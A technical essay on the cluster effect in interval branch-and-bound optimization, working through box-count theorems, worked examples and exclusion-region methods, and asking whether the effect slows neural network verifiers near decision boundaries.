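# The cluster effect in interval branch-and-bound, and whether it explains why neural network verifiers stall near decision boundaries

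## Branch-and-bound with interval bounds, and how small boxes pile up

The cluster effect is a slowdown in branch-and-bound, a family of algorithms that find the lowest value of a function over a region and prove that the function goes no lower. These algorithms split the region into boxes, compute a lower bound on the function in each box, and discard the boxes whose bound exceeds a function value already found elsewhere. They discard boxes quickly far from a minimizer (a point where the function takes its lowest value), but near one they split repeatedly and end up with many tiny boxes that they can neither discard nor accept. Processing these boxes often dominates the work of the whole search, according to Schichl, Markót and Neumaier in *Exclusion regions for optimization problems*. Many papers call this effect the "cluster problem".

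Many neural network verifiers also use branch-and-bound. These programs try to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in some region. The region often surrounds a single input, and the proof gets harder as that input approaches a decision boundary, the surface where the network's predicted class changes. The cluster effect may explain this difficulty. To judge whether it does, we need to look at the search algorithm in some detail and work one example through to the end.

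### Boxes, bounds and the search

A box is a product of intervals, one for each of the n input variables. Its width h is the length of its longest side.

An inclusion function for a function f returns, for any box, an interval that contains every value f takes on that box. The simplest one replaces each variable with its interval and does the calculation in interval arithmetic. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], the difference is [a − d, b − c], and the product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of endpoints. Computers round, so interval software rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. Puranik and Sahinidis (2017) explain in *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* that this prevents solutions from being lost to rounding error.

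The interval always contains the function's true range, but it is often much too wide. *Certified Global Minima for a Benchmark of Difficult Optimization Problems* (2020) gives the example x⁴ − 4x² on [−1, 4], where the true range is [−4, 192] and interval arithmetic returns [−64, 256]. The excess arises because x occurs twice, and the calculation lets x be 0 in x⁴ while it is 4 in 4x². The bounding gap is the true minimum over a box minus the computed lower bound, here −4 − (−64) = 60. On the smaller box [3, 4], the true minimum is 45 and the computed bound is 17, so the gap falls to 28. The bound of 17 is enough to discard this box, because the function equals −3 at x = 1 and so cannot have its minimum in [3, 4].

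The basic algorithm repeats this step. The version below comes from Du and Kearfott's *The Cluster Problem in Multivariate Global Optimization*, with small changes to the order of the steps.

1. Apply the inclusion function to the starting box, and put the box on a list together with the lower end of the resulting interval, which is the box's lower bound. Evaluate f at the midpoint of the box and record the result as the best value so far.
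2. Take from the list the box with the smallest lower bound. Evaluate f at its midpoint, and if the result is lower than the best value, record it instead.
3. Bisect the box, that is, cut it in half across its longest side.
4. Compute a lower bound for each half and put both halves on the list.
5. Discard every box on the list whose lower bound exceeds the best value. This is the midpoint test.
6. Stop if the stopping rule holds. Otherwise go back to step 2.

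Ichida and Fujii suggested the midpoint evaluation in 1979, according to *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020). The upper end of a box's interval could also serve as the best value, but it would be a poor one, since the function may not reach it anywhere in the box. The midpoint test never discards a global minimizer, because the box around it has a lower bound no higher than the true minimum, and the best value is at least the true minimum. So the surviving boxes, those that no test has discarded at a given width, together contain every global minimizer. Practical solvers add other tests, which Du and Kearfott left out to see how well the midpoint test works alone.

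Two stopping rules are in use. Du and Kearfott stop when every box on the list is narrower than a preset width. Wechsung, Schaber and Barton (2013), in *The cluster problem revisited*, stop when the best value and the smallest lower bound on the list differ by at most ε, the termination tolerance. Here ε means a difference in function values and h means a width, though the older papers write ε for the width. Kannan and Barton (2017), in *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization*, use a related variant that discards a box as soon as its lower bound comes within ε of the best value, and they note that this leaves the worst-case box counts unchanged.

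Most of what follows depends on how fast the bounding gap shrinks as boxes get smaller. Wechsung and colleagues say that an inclusion function has convergence order β with prefactor K if the gap on small boxes of width h is at most K times h to the power β. Halving the width therefore halves the limit on the gap when β = 1 (first order) and divides it by four when β = 2 (second order). Du and Kearfott instead compared the width of the computed interval with the width of the true range, which also counts the error at the upper end. Only the lower end matters for discarding a box, so the newer definition is more convenient, but both lead to the same conclusions.

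### One minimum, two ways of bounding it

On the interval [0, 2], the function f(x) = (x − 1)² has a minimum of 0 at x = 1. Since 1 is also the midpoint of the interval, the algorithm has the exact answer after step 1, and all the remaining work goes into proving that no smaller value exists.

Suppose the inclusion function is X(X − 2) + 1, which is the same function multiplied out a little, with the interval X in place of x. Suppose also that the algorithm has cut the region near 1 into boxes of equal width h, and number the boxes to the right of 1 outward from k = 0, so that the k-th one is [1 + kh, 1 + (k + 1)h]. On this box X − 2 is the interval [−1 + kh, −1 + (k + 1)h]. Near x = 1 it is negative while X is positive, so the smallest product pairs the largest value of X with the most negative value of X − 2:

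(1 + (k + 1)h)(−1 + kh) = −1 − h + k(k + 1)h².

Adding 1 gives the lower bound −h + k(k + 1)h². The k-th box to the left of 1 has the same bound. The midpoint test discards a box when its bound is above 0, so the k-th box on either side survives if k(k + 1)h is at most 1.

At h = 0.01, the product k(k + 1)h is 0.9 for k = 9 and 1.1 for k = 10, so boxes 0 to 9 survive on each side, 20 in all. At h = 0.0001 the count is 200, and at h = 0.000001 it is 2,000. Each time h shrinks by a factor of 100, the number of leftover boxes grows tenfold. The total is roughly 2/√h, which grows without limit as h shrinks.

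At h = 1/512 the formula leaves 46 boxes. Halving them makes 92 boxes of width 1/1024, and 64 of those remain after the test. The test discards about three in ten boxes in every round, but bisection doubles the number of boxes each time, so the total still grows.

Now bound the same function in another way. The mean value form takes the midpoint c of the box, encloses the derivative over the box in an interval F′(X), and returns f(c) + F′(X)(X − c). It is a valid inclusion function because f cannot move away from f(c) faster than its steepest slope in the box allows. Here the derivative is 2(x − 1), which on the k-th box lies in [2kh, 2(k + 1)h], and X − c is [−h/2, h/2]. The smallest product is −(k + 1)h². The value at the midpoint is (k + ½)²h², and the sum is

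(k² + k + ¼)h² − (k + 1)h² = h²(k² − ¾).

For k = 0 this is negative, and the box survives. For k = 1 it is h²/4, which is positive for every h > 0. At every width, only the two boxes that touch the minimizer survive, and no midpoint test could discard them.

Boxes pile up near the minimizer because the function is so flat there that its rise is smaller than the error in the bound. At a distance d from the minimizer, the function has risen by only d². With X(X − 2) + 1, the gap between the bound and the true minimum on the k-th box of width h is h − kh², which is close to h. A box survives if the rise is smaller than the gap, so boxes survive out to a distance of roughly √h. When h is a millionth, √h is a thousandth, which leaves room for a thousand boxes on each side. The mean value form has a gap of only ¾h², which the rise exceeds less than one box away from the minimizer.

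In *The Cluster Problem in Global Optimization*, Kearfott and Du ran this example with a program that kept halving [0, 2] until the boxes were narrower than a chosen limit, so the final width is always a power of ½. They tried both the mean value form and a second-order Taylor form, which also uses the second derivative.

| Width limit | Final width h | Boxes left, X(X − 2) + 1 | Boxes left, mean value form | Boxes left, Taylor form |
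|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2⁻⁷ | 22 | 6 | 2 |
| 10⁻³ | 2⁻¹⁰ | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2⁻¹⁴ | 256 | 6 | 2 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2⁻¹⁷ | 724 | 6 | 2 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2⁻²⁰ | 2,048 | 6 | 2 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 2⁻²⁴ | 8,192 | 6 | 2 |

The condition k(k + 1)h ≤ 1 reproduces every number in the first column of counts exactly. For the mean value column, the calculation above gives 2, but Kearfott and Du's program kept 6, a difference they do not explain. Both counts stay constant as h shrinks, which is what separates a second-order bound from a first-order one. The pile does not depend on the cuts landing exactly on the minimizer. When Kearfott and Du started from [0.101, 5], where no cut ever falls on x = 1, the first-order bound left 7,402 boxes at the finest limit, the number 2/√h predicts for the width their program reached.

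The two bounds differ even more under the stopping rule based on ε. To prove the minimum to within ε = 0.000001, the first-order bound needs boxes of width 0.000001 next to the minimizer, because its gap there equals the box width h. The mean value form needs only ¾h² ≤ ε, which holds for widths up to about 0.00115. Its boxes can therefore be about a thousand times wider, and it needs two of them.

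How the function is written matters as well as the order. Expanding the same parabola as X² − 2X + 1 gives a gap of about 2h instead of h, and 29 boxes survive at h = 0.01 instead of 20. Writing it as (X − 1)² gives the exact range in interval arithmetic because X occurs only once, and only the two boxes at the minimizer remain. Such a form is easy to find for a parabola, but a function with thousands of operations usually has none, so one has to accept some β and K.

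The number of surviving boxes also depends on how fast the function rises from its minimum. If its growth exponent is γ, then near the minimizer it rises at least in proportion to the distance raised to the power γ. A smooth minimum whose Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) is positive definite has γ = 2, and a sharp one, like the bottom of |x|, has γ = 1. Kearfott and Du's runs include a case with γ = 1. On the interval [1.01, 5], the parabola has its lowest point at the left end, where its slope is 0.02. The rise over k boxes is then about 0.02kh against a gap of about h, so some 50 boxes should survive at any small width. Their program's count settled at 51. A first-order bound can therefore be good enough when the minimum is sharp, although 51 boxes is a lot for a one-dimensional problem.

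In n dimensions, small boxes pile up along every axis, so their total number is roughly the count per axis raised to the n-th power. Du and Kearfott's theorem makes this precise.

### Proving that a network's output stays positive

A neural network verifier works on a slightly different problem. Given a function f and a box of inputs, it has to prove that f(x) > 0 for every x in the box. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) states this verification query in the same form for α,β-CROWN, one of the leading verifiers. The function f includes the network and any other computation needed to express the property. For an image classifier, f might be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

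Such an f is a margin function that is positive where the network satisfies the property. The margin δ is the minimum of f over the region. For a classifier, the region is typically a box containing every input that differs from a given image by at most ρ, the perturbation radius, in each coordinate. Enlarging the region cannot raise the minimum, so δ never increases as ρ grows. The critical radius is the largest ρ for which the property holds. Just below this radius, the region almost touches the decision boundary and δ is close to zero.

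α,β-CROWN and related verifiers compute lower bounds by linear bound propagation. For each nonlinear operation in the network, the method finds two linear functions, one below the operation and one above it, over the range of inputs the operation can receive. It then works backward from the output, layer by layer, until it has a single linear function of the network's input that lies below f on the whole box. Setting each input variable to the lower end of its interval if its coefficient is positive, and to the upper end if it is negative, gives the minimum of this function over the box without a search. Li and colleagues estimate that the bound takes about as much computation as one backward gradient pass, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at a time.

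Unstable neurons are the usual source of error. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input range [ℓ, u] lies entirely on one side of zero, the neuron is exactly linear there and adds no error. If the range straddles zero, the neuron is unstable, and the upper line has to run from (ℓ, 0) to (u, u). At input 0, this line is above the true output by u|ℓ|/(u − ℓ), which is 0.5 for the range [−1, 1].

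Input splitting branches as in the numbered algorithm, by cutting the input box in half and bounding each half separately. Smaller boxes give the neurons narrower input ranges, so more of those ranges lie entirely on one side of zero. The simplest choice is to cut the longest side. α,β-CROWN also offers a rule that weights each side's length by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound. Li and colleagues often prefer this rule, though they say it does not always help.

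Activation splitting keeps the input box whole and splits on an unstable neuron. The verifier makes two subproblems, one in which the neuron is on (its input is at least 0) and one in which it is off. The neuron is linear in each subproblem, so its error is zero.

A function with two neurons illustrates both input splitting and neuron splitting. Let f(x) = 0.3 + ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(x) on [−1, 1]. The two ReLU terms cancel, so f equals 0.3 everywhere. Plain interval arithmetic treats the terms as unrelated and gives a lower bound of −1.7. Linear bound propagation reaches −0.7 with the best choice of lines, which is still too low to prove that f is positive. Splitting the input at 0 makes both neurons stable in each half, so linear bound propagation then gives exactly 0.3 and completes the proof. Fixing the first neuron as on or off has the same effect here, because the sign of its input determines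 the sign of the other's.

A verifier that splits inputs thus runs almost the same search as the minimizer of a parabola, with zero in place of the best value found so far. It discards a box once the lower bound there is above zero, and the proof is complete when no boxes remain. Meanwhile it looks for an input where f is not positive, which would disprove the property. If time runs out first, the result is inconclusive. Unlike the minimizer, the verifier can use the margin by which f exceeds zero. It can discard a box as soon as the bounding gap is smaller than the value of f there, without locating the minimum. When δ is large, this happens early, on wide boxes. When δ is close to zero, discarding boxes around the lowest point of f depends on how the bounding gap compares with the growth of f, as it did for the boxes around x = 1. A first-order bound could then leave many such boxes along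 every input dimension. It remains to be settled whether this is what slows verifiers near decision boundaries or whether the time goes elsewhere.

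## The first box counts, 1987 to 1994

Boxes also accumulate in programs that search a region for every solution of a system of equations. Morgan and Shapiro (1987), in *Box-bisection for solving second-degree systems and the problem of clustering*, studied a program that discards a box when the bounds show that some equation has no solution there, and splits every other box. The program has no test that can confirm a solution, so it keeps splitting around each one until the boxes reach the width limit. Kearfott (1987), in *Some Tests of Generalized Bisection*, compared this method with his own on problems that included two straight lines crossing at an angle θ. The crossing point is the only solution, but many boxes remained around it when θ was small.

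| Angle between the lines | Boxes left by Morgan and Shapiro's method | 2⌊1/tan θ⌋ + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 arc minute | 6,900 | 6,878 |
| 1° | 118 | 118 |
| 10° | 14 | 14 |
| 30° | 6 | 6 |

The last column assumes that one line is vertical, that the cuts fall exactly on it, and that the other line climbs 1/tan θ units for every unit it moves sideways. A box of width h survives if both lines touch it. In the column of boxes just to the right of the vertical line, the other line climbs h/tan θ, so it touches ⌊1/tan θ⌋ + 1 boxes, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. One more box touches the crossing point with its corner. The column on the left has the same number by symmetry. The formula matches three of the four counts exactly, and the fourth, 6,900, looks rounded.

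The boxes in this pile survive because the program tests the equations one at a time, and both lines pass through each box at different points. Loose bounds are not the cause, since each variable occurs once in each equation and interval arithmetic therefore gives the exact range. The number of boxes in the pile is the same at every width h, because h cancels out of the formula. Kearfott and Du later noted that the clustering they analyzed has a different cause from the clustering Morgan and Shapiro had studied.

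On a robot arm problem with eight unknowns and 16 solutions, Morgan and Shapiro's method ended with 22,968 boxes. Kearfott's program returned 16, one per solution, because it used an interval form of Newton's method that can prove a box contains exactly one solution.

### One variable

Kearfott and Du's theorem puts a limit on the number of surviving boxes for any smooth function of one variable. Their papers write α for the convergence order β. Suppose that f has a single minimizer x\* inside the search interval, that a cut falls on x\*, and that the best value found equals the true minimum. Let μ be the smallest second derivative of f on the part of the cluster to the right of x\*. Then the number of surviving boxes on that side is at most

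⌊√(2K/μ) · h^((β−2)/2)⌋ + 1,

and the left side has the same limit with its own μ.

For the parabola (x − 1)² bounded by X(X − 2) + 1, the second derivative is 2 and β is 1. Kearfott and Du count the excess width at both ends of the computed interval in K, so K is 2. At h = 2⁻²⁰ this gives a limit of 2,898 boxes, and their program left 2,048. If K counts only the error at the lower end, it is 1 and the limit drops to 2,050. Most of the slack in the first limit therefore comes from counting the error at the upper end, which has no effect on the midpoint test.

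They also treat minimizers at the end of the search interval. If the slope there is zero, half as many boxes remain as around an interior minimizer. At the finest limit, their program left 4,096 boxes on [1, 3] and 8,192 on [0, 2]. If the slope is s > 0, boxes survive only while the function's rise above the minimum, about s·kh, is below K·h^β. This gives k ≤ (K/s)·h^(β−1), a limit that is constant for a first-order bound and goes to zero with h for any higher order. The argument assumes only that the first derivative is continuous.

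The box count for x² − sin x can change abruptly when the interval is extended slightly to include the minimizer, near 0.4502. With a first-order bound, the count levels off at 20 on [0.46, 5]. On [0.45, 5], it reaches 4,671 at the finest limit and is still growing. The mean value form leaves at most 6 boxes on either interval.

The parabola on [1.01, 5], whose count settles at 51, behaves like a smooth minimum when the boxes are wide and like a sharp one when they are narrow. At the wider limits the count was still growing, from 10 to 24, 45 and 50, because the curvature matters more for wide boxes than the small slope at the endpoint. Once the pile is narrower than about 0.02, the slope matters more and the growth stops.

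The opposite case is a minimum where the second derivative is also zero. Kearfott and Du say that if the third derivative is positive, a severe cluster can occur for any order below 3. The third derivative can be positive only if the minimum is at an end of the search interval, because at an interior point the function would have lower values on one side. An interior minimum with zero second derivative therefore has zero third derivative too. The typical example is x⁴, where the threshold is order 4. Kearfott and Du describe bounds up to order 5 as requiring little computation in one variable, but they expected such bounds to be harder to obtain in several variables.

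### Rings of boxes

Du and Kearfott extended the count to n variables by reducing it to the one-variable argument. They divide the neighborhood of x\* into boxes of equal width h, with x\* at a corner where boxes meet, and group the boxes into rings. Ring k consists of the boxes that lie between kh and (k + 1)h from x\*, where distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate. Ring 0 contains the 2ⁿ boxes that touch x\*, and in two dimensions ring k has 8k + 4 boxes.

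The midpoint test discards a box when the true minimum of f over the box exceeds the best value by more than the bounding gap. The gap is at most K·h^β, so if the best value is f(x\*), the test discards every box on which f stays more than K·h^β above f(x\*).

Taylor's theorem shows how far f rises. The gradient is zero at x\*, so

f(x) − f(x\*) = ½ (x − x\*)ᵀ G(ξ) (x − x\*),

where G(ξ) is the Hessian at some point ξ between x\* and x. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue that the Hessian has anywhere in the cluster, and assume λ > 0. The right side is then at least ½λ times the squared length of x − x\*. Every point in ring k is at least kh away from x\*, so f has risen by at least ½λk²h² there.

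The test therefore discards all of ring k if K·h^β < ½λk²h², which is the same as k > q with

q = √(2K/λ) · h^((β−2)/2).

Only rings 0 to ⌊q⌋ can survive. Together they form a cube with 2⌊q⌋ + 2 boxes along each edge, which makes (2⌊q⌋ + 2)ⁿ boxes.

The formula in Du and Kearfott's Theorem 1 has 2⌊q⌋ + 1 instead, which appears to be a slip. With an exact inclusion function K is 0 and the printed formula allows one box, although 2ⁿ boxes touch x\* and the test can discard none of them. Their one-variable theorem has the right number. The difference is negligible when q is large, but with q = 1 in ten dimensions the printed formula gives 59,049 boxes instead of 1,048,576.

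Theorem 2 drops the assumption that x\* lies at a corner. The best value now comes from the corner nearest to x\*, which is at most h/2 away in each coordinate. If Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian in the cluster, this value exceeds the true minimum by at most nΛh²/8. The test then has to overcome that error as well as the bounding gap, and it discards ring k if

k² > (2K/λ) · h^(β−2) + nΛ/(4λ).

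The new term does not depend on h, so it does not change how the cluster grows, but it can be large. In two dimensions with Λ = 100λ it equals 50, so rings 0 to 7 may survive even if the inclusion function is exact. A solver can shrink the term by running an ordinary local descent to improve its best value, which takes very little computation compared with the search.

The count printed with Theorem 2 also needs a correction. It is the square root of the right side plus 1, raised to the n-th power, which covers only the boxes on one side of x\* in each dimension. In Kearfott and Du's one-variable run on [0.101, 5], the program left 7,402 boxes at the final width of about 7.3 × 10⁻⁸, but the printed formula allows only 5,235. Doubling the count per dimension gives 10,470, which is consistent with the run.

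Du and Kearfott draw three conclusions from Theorem 1 for a positive definite Hessian:

- If β < 2, the number of surviving boxes may grow without bound as h shrinks.
- If β = 2, the number may stay above 1 at every width, but it stays bounded.
- If β > 2, there is no cluster once h is small enough. Each minimizer is in a single box, unless it lies on a boundary between boxes.

They wrote "may" because the theorem gives only an upper limit. An exact inclusion function leaves no cluster, whatever order one can prove for it. The count can also be too high for two reasons. It includes every box in a ring if any one of them might survive, and it uses the smallest eigenvalue in every direction, although the function may be flat in only one. The second simplification adds little to the count when all eigenvalues are similar and a great deal when they are not.

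### The general growth rule

The cases that the two papers treat separately follow from a single calculation. Suppose that near x\* the function rises by at least c·d^γ at distance d, where c is a positive constant and γ is the growth exponent. A box at distance d can survive only if the rise is no greater than the bounding gap:

c·d^γ ≤ K·h^β, or d ≤ (K/c)^(1/γ) · h^(β/γ).

Dividing this distance by h gives the number of boxes along each half-axis, which is proportional to h^(β/γ − 1). In n dimensions the total is proportional to

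h^(n(β/γ − 1)).

The count grows without bound if β < γ and levels off if β = γ. If β > γ, the formula goes to zero, so only the boxes touching x\* are left.

| Growth near the minimizer | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (sharp) | constant | no cluster | no cluster |
| γ = 2 (positive definite Hessian) | h^(−n/2) | constant | no cluster |
| γ = 4 (like x⁴ in every direction) | h^(−3n/4) | h^(−n/2) | h^(−n/4) |

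Here "constant" means only independent of h. The constant contains (K/c)^(n/γ), which can be enormous in high dimensions if K is large, even for second-order bounds.

For a smooth minimum and a first-order bound, halving the box width h multiplies the number of remaining boxes by 2^(n/2), which is 32 in ten dimensions. There, halving every side of a box produces 1,024 smaller boxes, so the midpoint test discards about 97% of them even as the number of remaining boxes grows 32-fold.

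The rule changes slightly if the search stops at a termination tolerance ε. The boxes next to the minimizer then need K·h^β ≤ ε, and substituting the largest such width h gives a count proportional to ε^(n(1/γ − 1/β)). For smooth minima and first-order bounds this is ε^(−n/2), so two more decimal digits in the minimum value require 100 times as many boxes in two dimensions and ten billion times as many in ten.

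If the Hessian has one zero eigenvalue, f might rise like d⁴ along the corresponding direction and like d² along the others. Each direction contributes its own factor to the box count, and these factors multiply. Du and Kearfott say that a bound of at least order 3 is necessary when the Hessian is singular. For a smooth interior minimum of this kind, order 3 slows the growth and order 4 stops it. With order 3, the flat direction still contributes a factor of h^(−1/4), which is mild in practice because h has to shrink by a factor of 10,000 for the count to grow tenfold.

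For systems of equations, the rule also gives the same powers of h as a count by Schichl and Neumaier (2004) in *Exclusion Regions for Systems of Equations*. They consider a solution x\* of F(x) = 0 where the Jacobian (the matrix of first derivatives) is nonsingular, so the size of F rises in proportion to the distance from x\* and γ = 1. They divide the volume of the region where the bounds are too loose to rule out a solution by the volume of a box. The number of leftover boxes is at least proportional to Cⁿ/det F′(x\*) for first-order bounds and (Ch)ⁿ/det F′(x\*) for second-order bounds, where C measures the overestimation.

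Their formula also contains the determinant of the Jacobian, which is small when the equations are nearly dependent. For two lines, with each equation scaled so that its gradient has length 1, the determinant is sin θ. Morgan and Shapiro's counts grow in the same way, roughly like 2/sin θ for small angles, although they used exact bounds.

### Two test functions

Du and Kearfott ran the basic algorithm on two functions of two variables, starting both times from the box [−10, 20] × [−3, 10]. They repeated each run four times, halving the width limit each time.

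The first function is f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + 1)² + (x₂ − 1)², with its minimum of 0 at (−1, 1). The first-order bound comes from multiplying out each square, as in the one-variable example, which gives X₁(X₁ + 2) + X₂(X₂ − 2) + 2. The preprint has X₁(X₁ − 2) instead of X₁(X₁ + 2), which would put the minimum at (1, 1). It also has a stray factor of ½ in the mean value form, and its formula for the ratio of the counts at two widths is inverted. All three look like typing errors, since the reported counts fit the corrected versions.

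The counts for the first-order bound can be predicted from an area. Near the minimizer each of the two squares contributes a bounding gap about equal to the side of the box in that direction, so the total gap is h₁ + h₂. A box survives if its distance d from the minimizer satisfies d² ≤ h₁ + h₂, and the surviving boxes fill a disc of area π(h₁ + h₂). Dividing by the area of one box gives

π(h₁ + h₂)/(h₁h₂).

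At the limit of 0.1, repeated bisection of the starting box produces sides of h₁ = 30/2⁹ ≈ 0.0586 and h₂ = 13/2⁸ ≈ 0.0508, and the estimate is 115 boxes. Halving the limit doubles the estimate. Applying the discard condition to every box in the final grid gives an exact count.

| Width limit | Boxes left, first-order bound | Area estimate | Exact count | Boxes left, mean value form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
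| 0.1 | 119 | 115 | 117 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 236 | 231 | 234 | 12 |
| 0.025 | 467 | 462 | 465 | 14 |
| 0.0125 | 927 | 924 | 925 | 12 |
| 0.00625 | 1,057 | 1,848 | 1,855 | 11 |

The first four reported counts are within 4% of the area estimate, and each is exactly two more than the exact count. The fifth, 1,057, is far too low. Du and Kearfott do not comment on it and say that their results closely match the theory. If the program had again left two more boxes than the exact count, the entry would be 1,857, so 1,057 is probably a one-digit misprint.

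The disc also shows that the ring argument overcounts, because the rings form a square around the disc with 4/π ≈ 1.27 times its area. In ten dimensions, a cube has about 400 times the volume of the largest ball that fits inside it, so the theorem's limit can be hundreds of times too high even for a perfectly round minimum, although its power of h is right.

For the mean value form, the one-variable calculation carries over. If x\* is at a corner and both sides are h, the lower bound on a box k₁ steps out in one direction and k₂ in the other is h²(k₁² + k₂² − 3/2). The box survives if k₁² + k₂² ≤ 3/2, which leaves (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in each of the four quadrants, or 12 boxes. The program left between 11 and 14. Its boxes were not quite square and the minimizer was not at a corner, which could easily account for a difference of one or two.

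The second function is the six-hump camel back function,

4x₁² − 2.1x₁⁴ + x₁⁶/3 + x₁x₂ − 4x₂² + 4x₂⁴,

a standard test problem. It has two global minimizers in the starting box and 15 critical points (points where the gradient is zero) in total.

| Width limit | Boxes left, first-order bound | Boxes left, mean value form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 35 |
| 0.05 | 149 | 23 |
| 0.025 | 291 | 29 |
| 0.0125 | 571 | 29 |
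| 0.00625 | 1,140 | 27 |

From the second row on, the first-order count doubles each time the limit is halved, matching the rule for n = 2, β = 1 and γ = 2. The count for the mean value form settles at a little under 30 boxes, or about 14 per minimizer, close to the count for the first function.

Du and Kearfott included this function because their theorem covers only a small region around one minimizer. They offer the run, in place of a proof, as evidence that the rest of the search does not affect the result. They argue that nonconvex regions have large function values, so the midpoint test rejects them quickly. This works for the camel back function, whose other critical points lie well above the global minimum, but it would work less well for a function with a local minimum only slightly higher than the global one. If the two minima differ by Δ, boxes near the local one can survive, and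 form their own cluster, until K·h^β falls below Δ.

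## Removing boxes around a known minimizer, 1990s to 2014

The counts so far are for a search that clears the neighborhood of a minimizer box by box with the midpoint test. By the time a cluster forms, the search has usually located the minimizer to many digits but has not proved that no other point nearby is as good. Several methods use derivatives of f to prove this for a whole neighborhood at once, then delete the neighborhood from the search without changing the inclusion function.

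### Proving that a box holds one critical point

A minimizer in the interior of the search region is a critical point, so in one variable f′ is zero there. The interval Newton test takes a box X with midpoint c and an interval F″(X) that contains every value of the second derivative on X, and computes

N(X) = c − f′(c)/F″(X).

Suppose F″(X) contains only positive numbers. Then f′ increases throughout X and has at most one zero there. If x\* is that zero, the mean value theorem gives f′(c) = f″(ξ)(c − x\*) for some ξ in X, so x\* = c − f′(c)/f″(ξ), which lies in N(X). The search can therefore discard X if N(X) and X do not overlap.

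If N(X) lies inside X, then X contains exactly one critical point. To see that one exists, suppose f′ were positive on X = [a, b]. Then f′(c) would be larger than f′(c) − f′(a) = f″(ξ)(c − a) for some ξ, so the point c − f′(c)/f″(ξ), which is in N(X), would lie to the left of a, outside X. The same argument with b in place of a rules out a negative f′.

The function f(x) = x⁴ − 4x² has its minimum on [−1, 4] at √2 ≈ 1.41421, where its value is −4. For X = [1.2, 1.6], f′(1.4) = −0.224 and F″(X) = 12X² − 8 = [9.28, 22.72], so N(X) is about [1.4098, 1.4242]. This lies inside X, which proves that X contains exactly one critical point. Applying N to this narrower interval gives [1.41417, 1.41427], so two steps reduce the width from 0.4 to 0.0001.

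In n variables the Hessian takes the place of f″. Krawczyk's version of the test avoids dividing by an interval matrix. It uses a point z near the minimizer and an ordinary matrix C that approximates the inverse of the Hessian at z:

K(X) = z − C∇f(z) − (C·H(X) − I)(X − z),

where H(X) is an interval matrix enclosing the Hessian on X and I is the identity matrix. K(X) contains every value on X of the map that sends x to x − C∇f(x). This map leaves a point in place only if the gradient is zero there. If K(X) lies inside X, the map sends X into itself, and by Brouwer's theorem a continuous map from a box into itself leaves at least one point in place. If K(X) lies in the interior of X, there is only one such point. Schichl and Neumaier trace the test to lecture notes that William Kahan wrote in 1968. It costs one interval Hessian and about n³ arithmetic operations.

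The deletion is valid even though the test does not show that the critical point is a minimizer. Any other global minimizer in X would also be a critical point, and the test has ruled out a second one.

### Epsilon-inflation and back-boxing

Epsilon-inflation finds a large box that passes the test. (The epsilon in the name refers to a small widening, not the termination tolerance ε.) It starts from a tiny box around an approximate minimizer and widens the box until the test fails. If the width doubles each time, 20 tests are enough to get from a millionth to 1. The search then deletes the widest box that passed, except for a tiny box around the critical point. Kearfott (2014), in *Some Observations on Exclusion Regions in Branch and Bound Algorithms*, credits Siegfried Rump with a method that computes both boxes, making the outer one as large as possible and the inner one as small as possible.

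Back-boxing comes from Ronald Van Iwaarden's 1996 doctoral thesis. It deletes a box around a known minimizer if f is strictly convex on the box, since a strictly convex function has at most one minimizer. In one variable, f is strictly convex on a box X if F″(X) is positive. In n variables, it is strictly convex if every matrix in H(X) is positive definite. Back-boxing again requires an interval Hessian, plus a test for definiteness.

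For x⁴ − 4x², the interval second derivative 12X² − 8 is positive on [0.82, 4], so back-boxing can delete all of that interval except the tiny box around √2. This leaves [−1, 0.82] to search. Interval arithmetic gives lower bounds of about −3.94 on [−1, −0.5], −1 on [−0.5, 0] and −2.69 on [0, 0.82]. All three are above the minimum of −4, so the search ends. Near √2 the function rises by about 8d² at distance d, and the bounding gap for a box of width h is about 11.3h. Without the deletion, about 2,400 boxes would be left at a width of one millionth.

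Deleting a small box from the middle of a larger one leaves a region that is not a box, but the search can cut it into boxes. It slices off the parts on either side of the hole in the first dimension, then does the same to the middle piece in the second dimension, and so on. In n dimensions, this makes at most 2n new boxes. Kearfott (1998) calls this step box complementation and lists it among the ways his solver GlobSol subdivides a region.

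### Why a fixed radius ends the pile

By the growth rule, the pile has radius (K/c)^(1/γ) · h^(β/γ). This radius goes to zero as h shrinks, whatever the order of the bound, even when the number of boxes in the pile goes to infinity. Removing a neighborhood of fixed radius R around the minimizer therefore removes the whole pile once h is small enough.

For (x − 1)² with the first-order bound, the cluster has a radius of about √h. If the deleted neighborhood has radius R = 0.1, the cluster fits inside it when h is about 0.01. The cluster then has 20 boxes, which is about the most it will ever have. More exactly, the lower bound on a box that starts at distance d from the minimizer is d² + dh − h. At d = 0.1 this is positive for every h below 0.011, so no box narrower than that survives outside [0.9, 1.1].

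The amount of work still depends on the radius R. With this first-order bound, the search can discard a box at distance d only once its width is down to about d². If it could choose widths freely, it would need about 1/R − 1 boxes on each side of the minimizer to cover the rest of [0, 2], or 18 in total for R = 0.1. Bisection at most roughly doubles this number, because it may halve a box that is only slightly too wide. In n dimensions, the same calculation gives a number proportional to (K/c)ⁿ · R^(−n), so halving R in ten dimensions multiplies the work by 1,024. With a second-order bound, the number grows only with the logarithm of 1/R. The deletion removes the dependence on h, but the number of boxes is still exponential in n.

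This also limits what a shrinking neighborhood can achieve. In a 1987 analysis of systems of equations, Kearfott made the radius of the deleted box proportional to √h, where h is the width at which the search stops. That is more than enough to cover the pile near a regular solution, where a first-order bound leaves a pile with a radius proportional to h. Near a smooth minimum, the radius of the pile is also proportional to √h, so the deleted box covers it only if the constant of proportionality is large enough. Even then, the final list is short but the work is about the same, because in the parabola example the search still has to process about 2/√h boxes outside the deleted one, as many as the pile would have contained.

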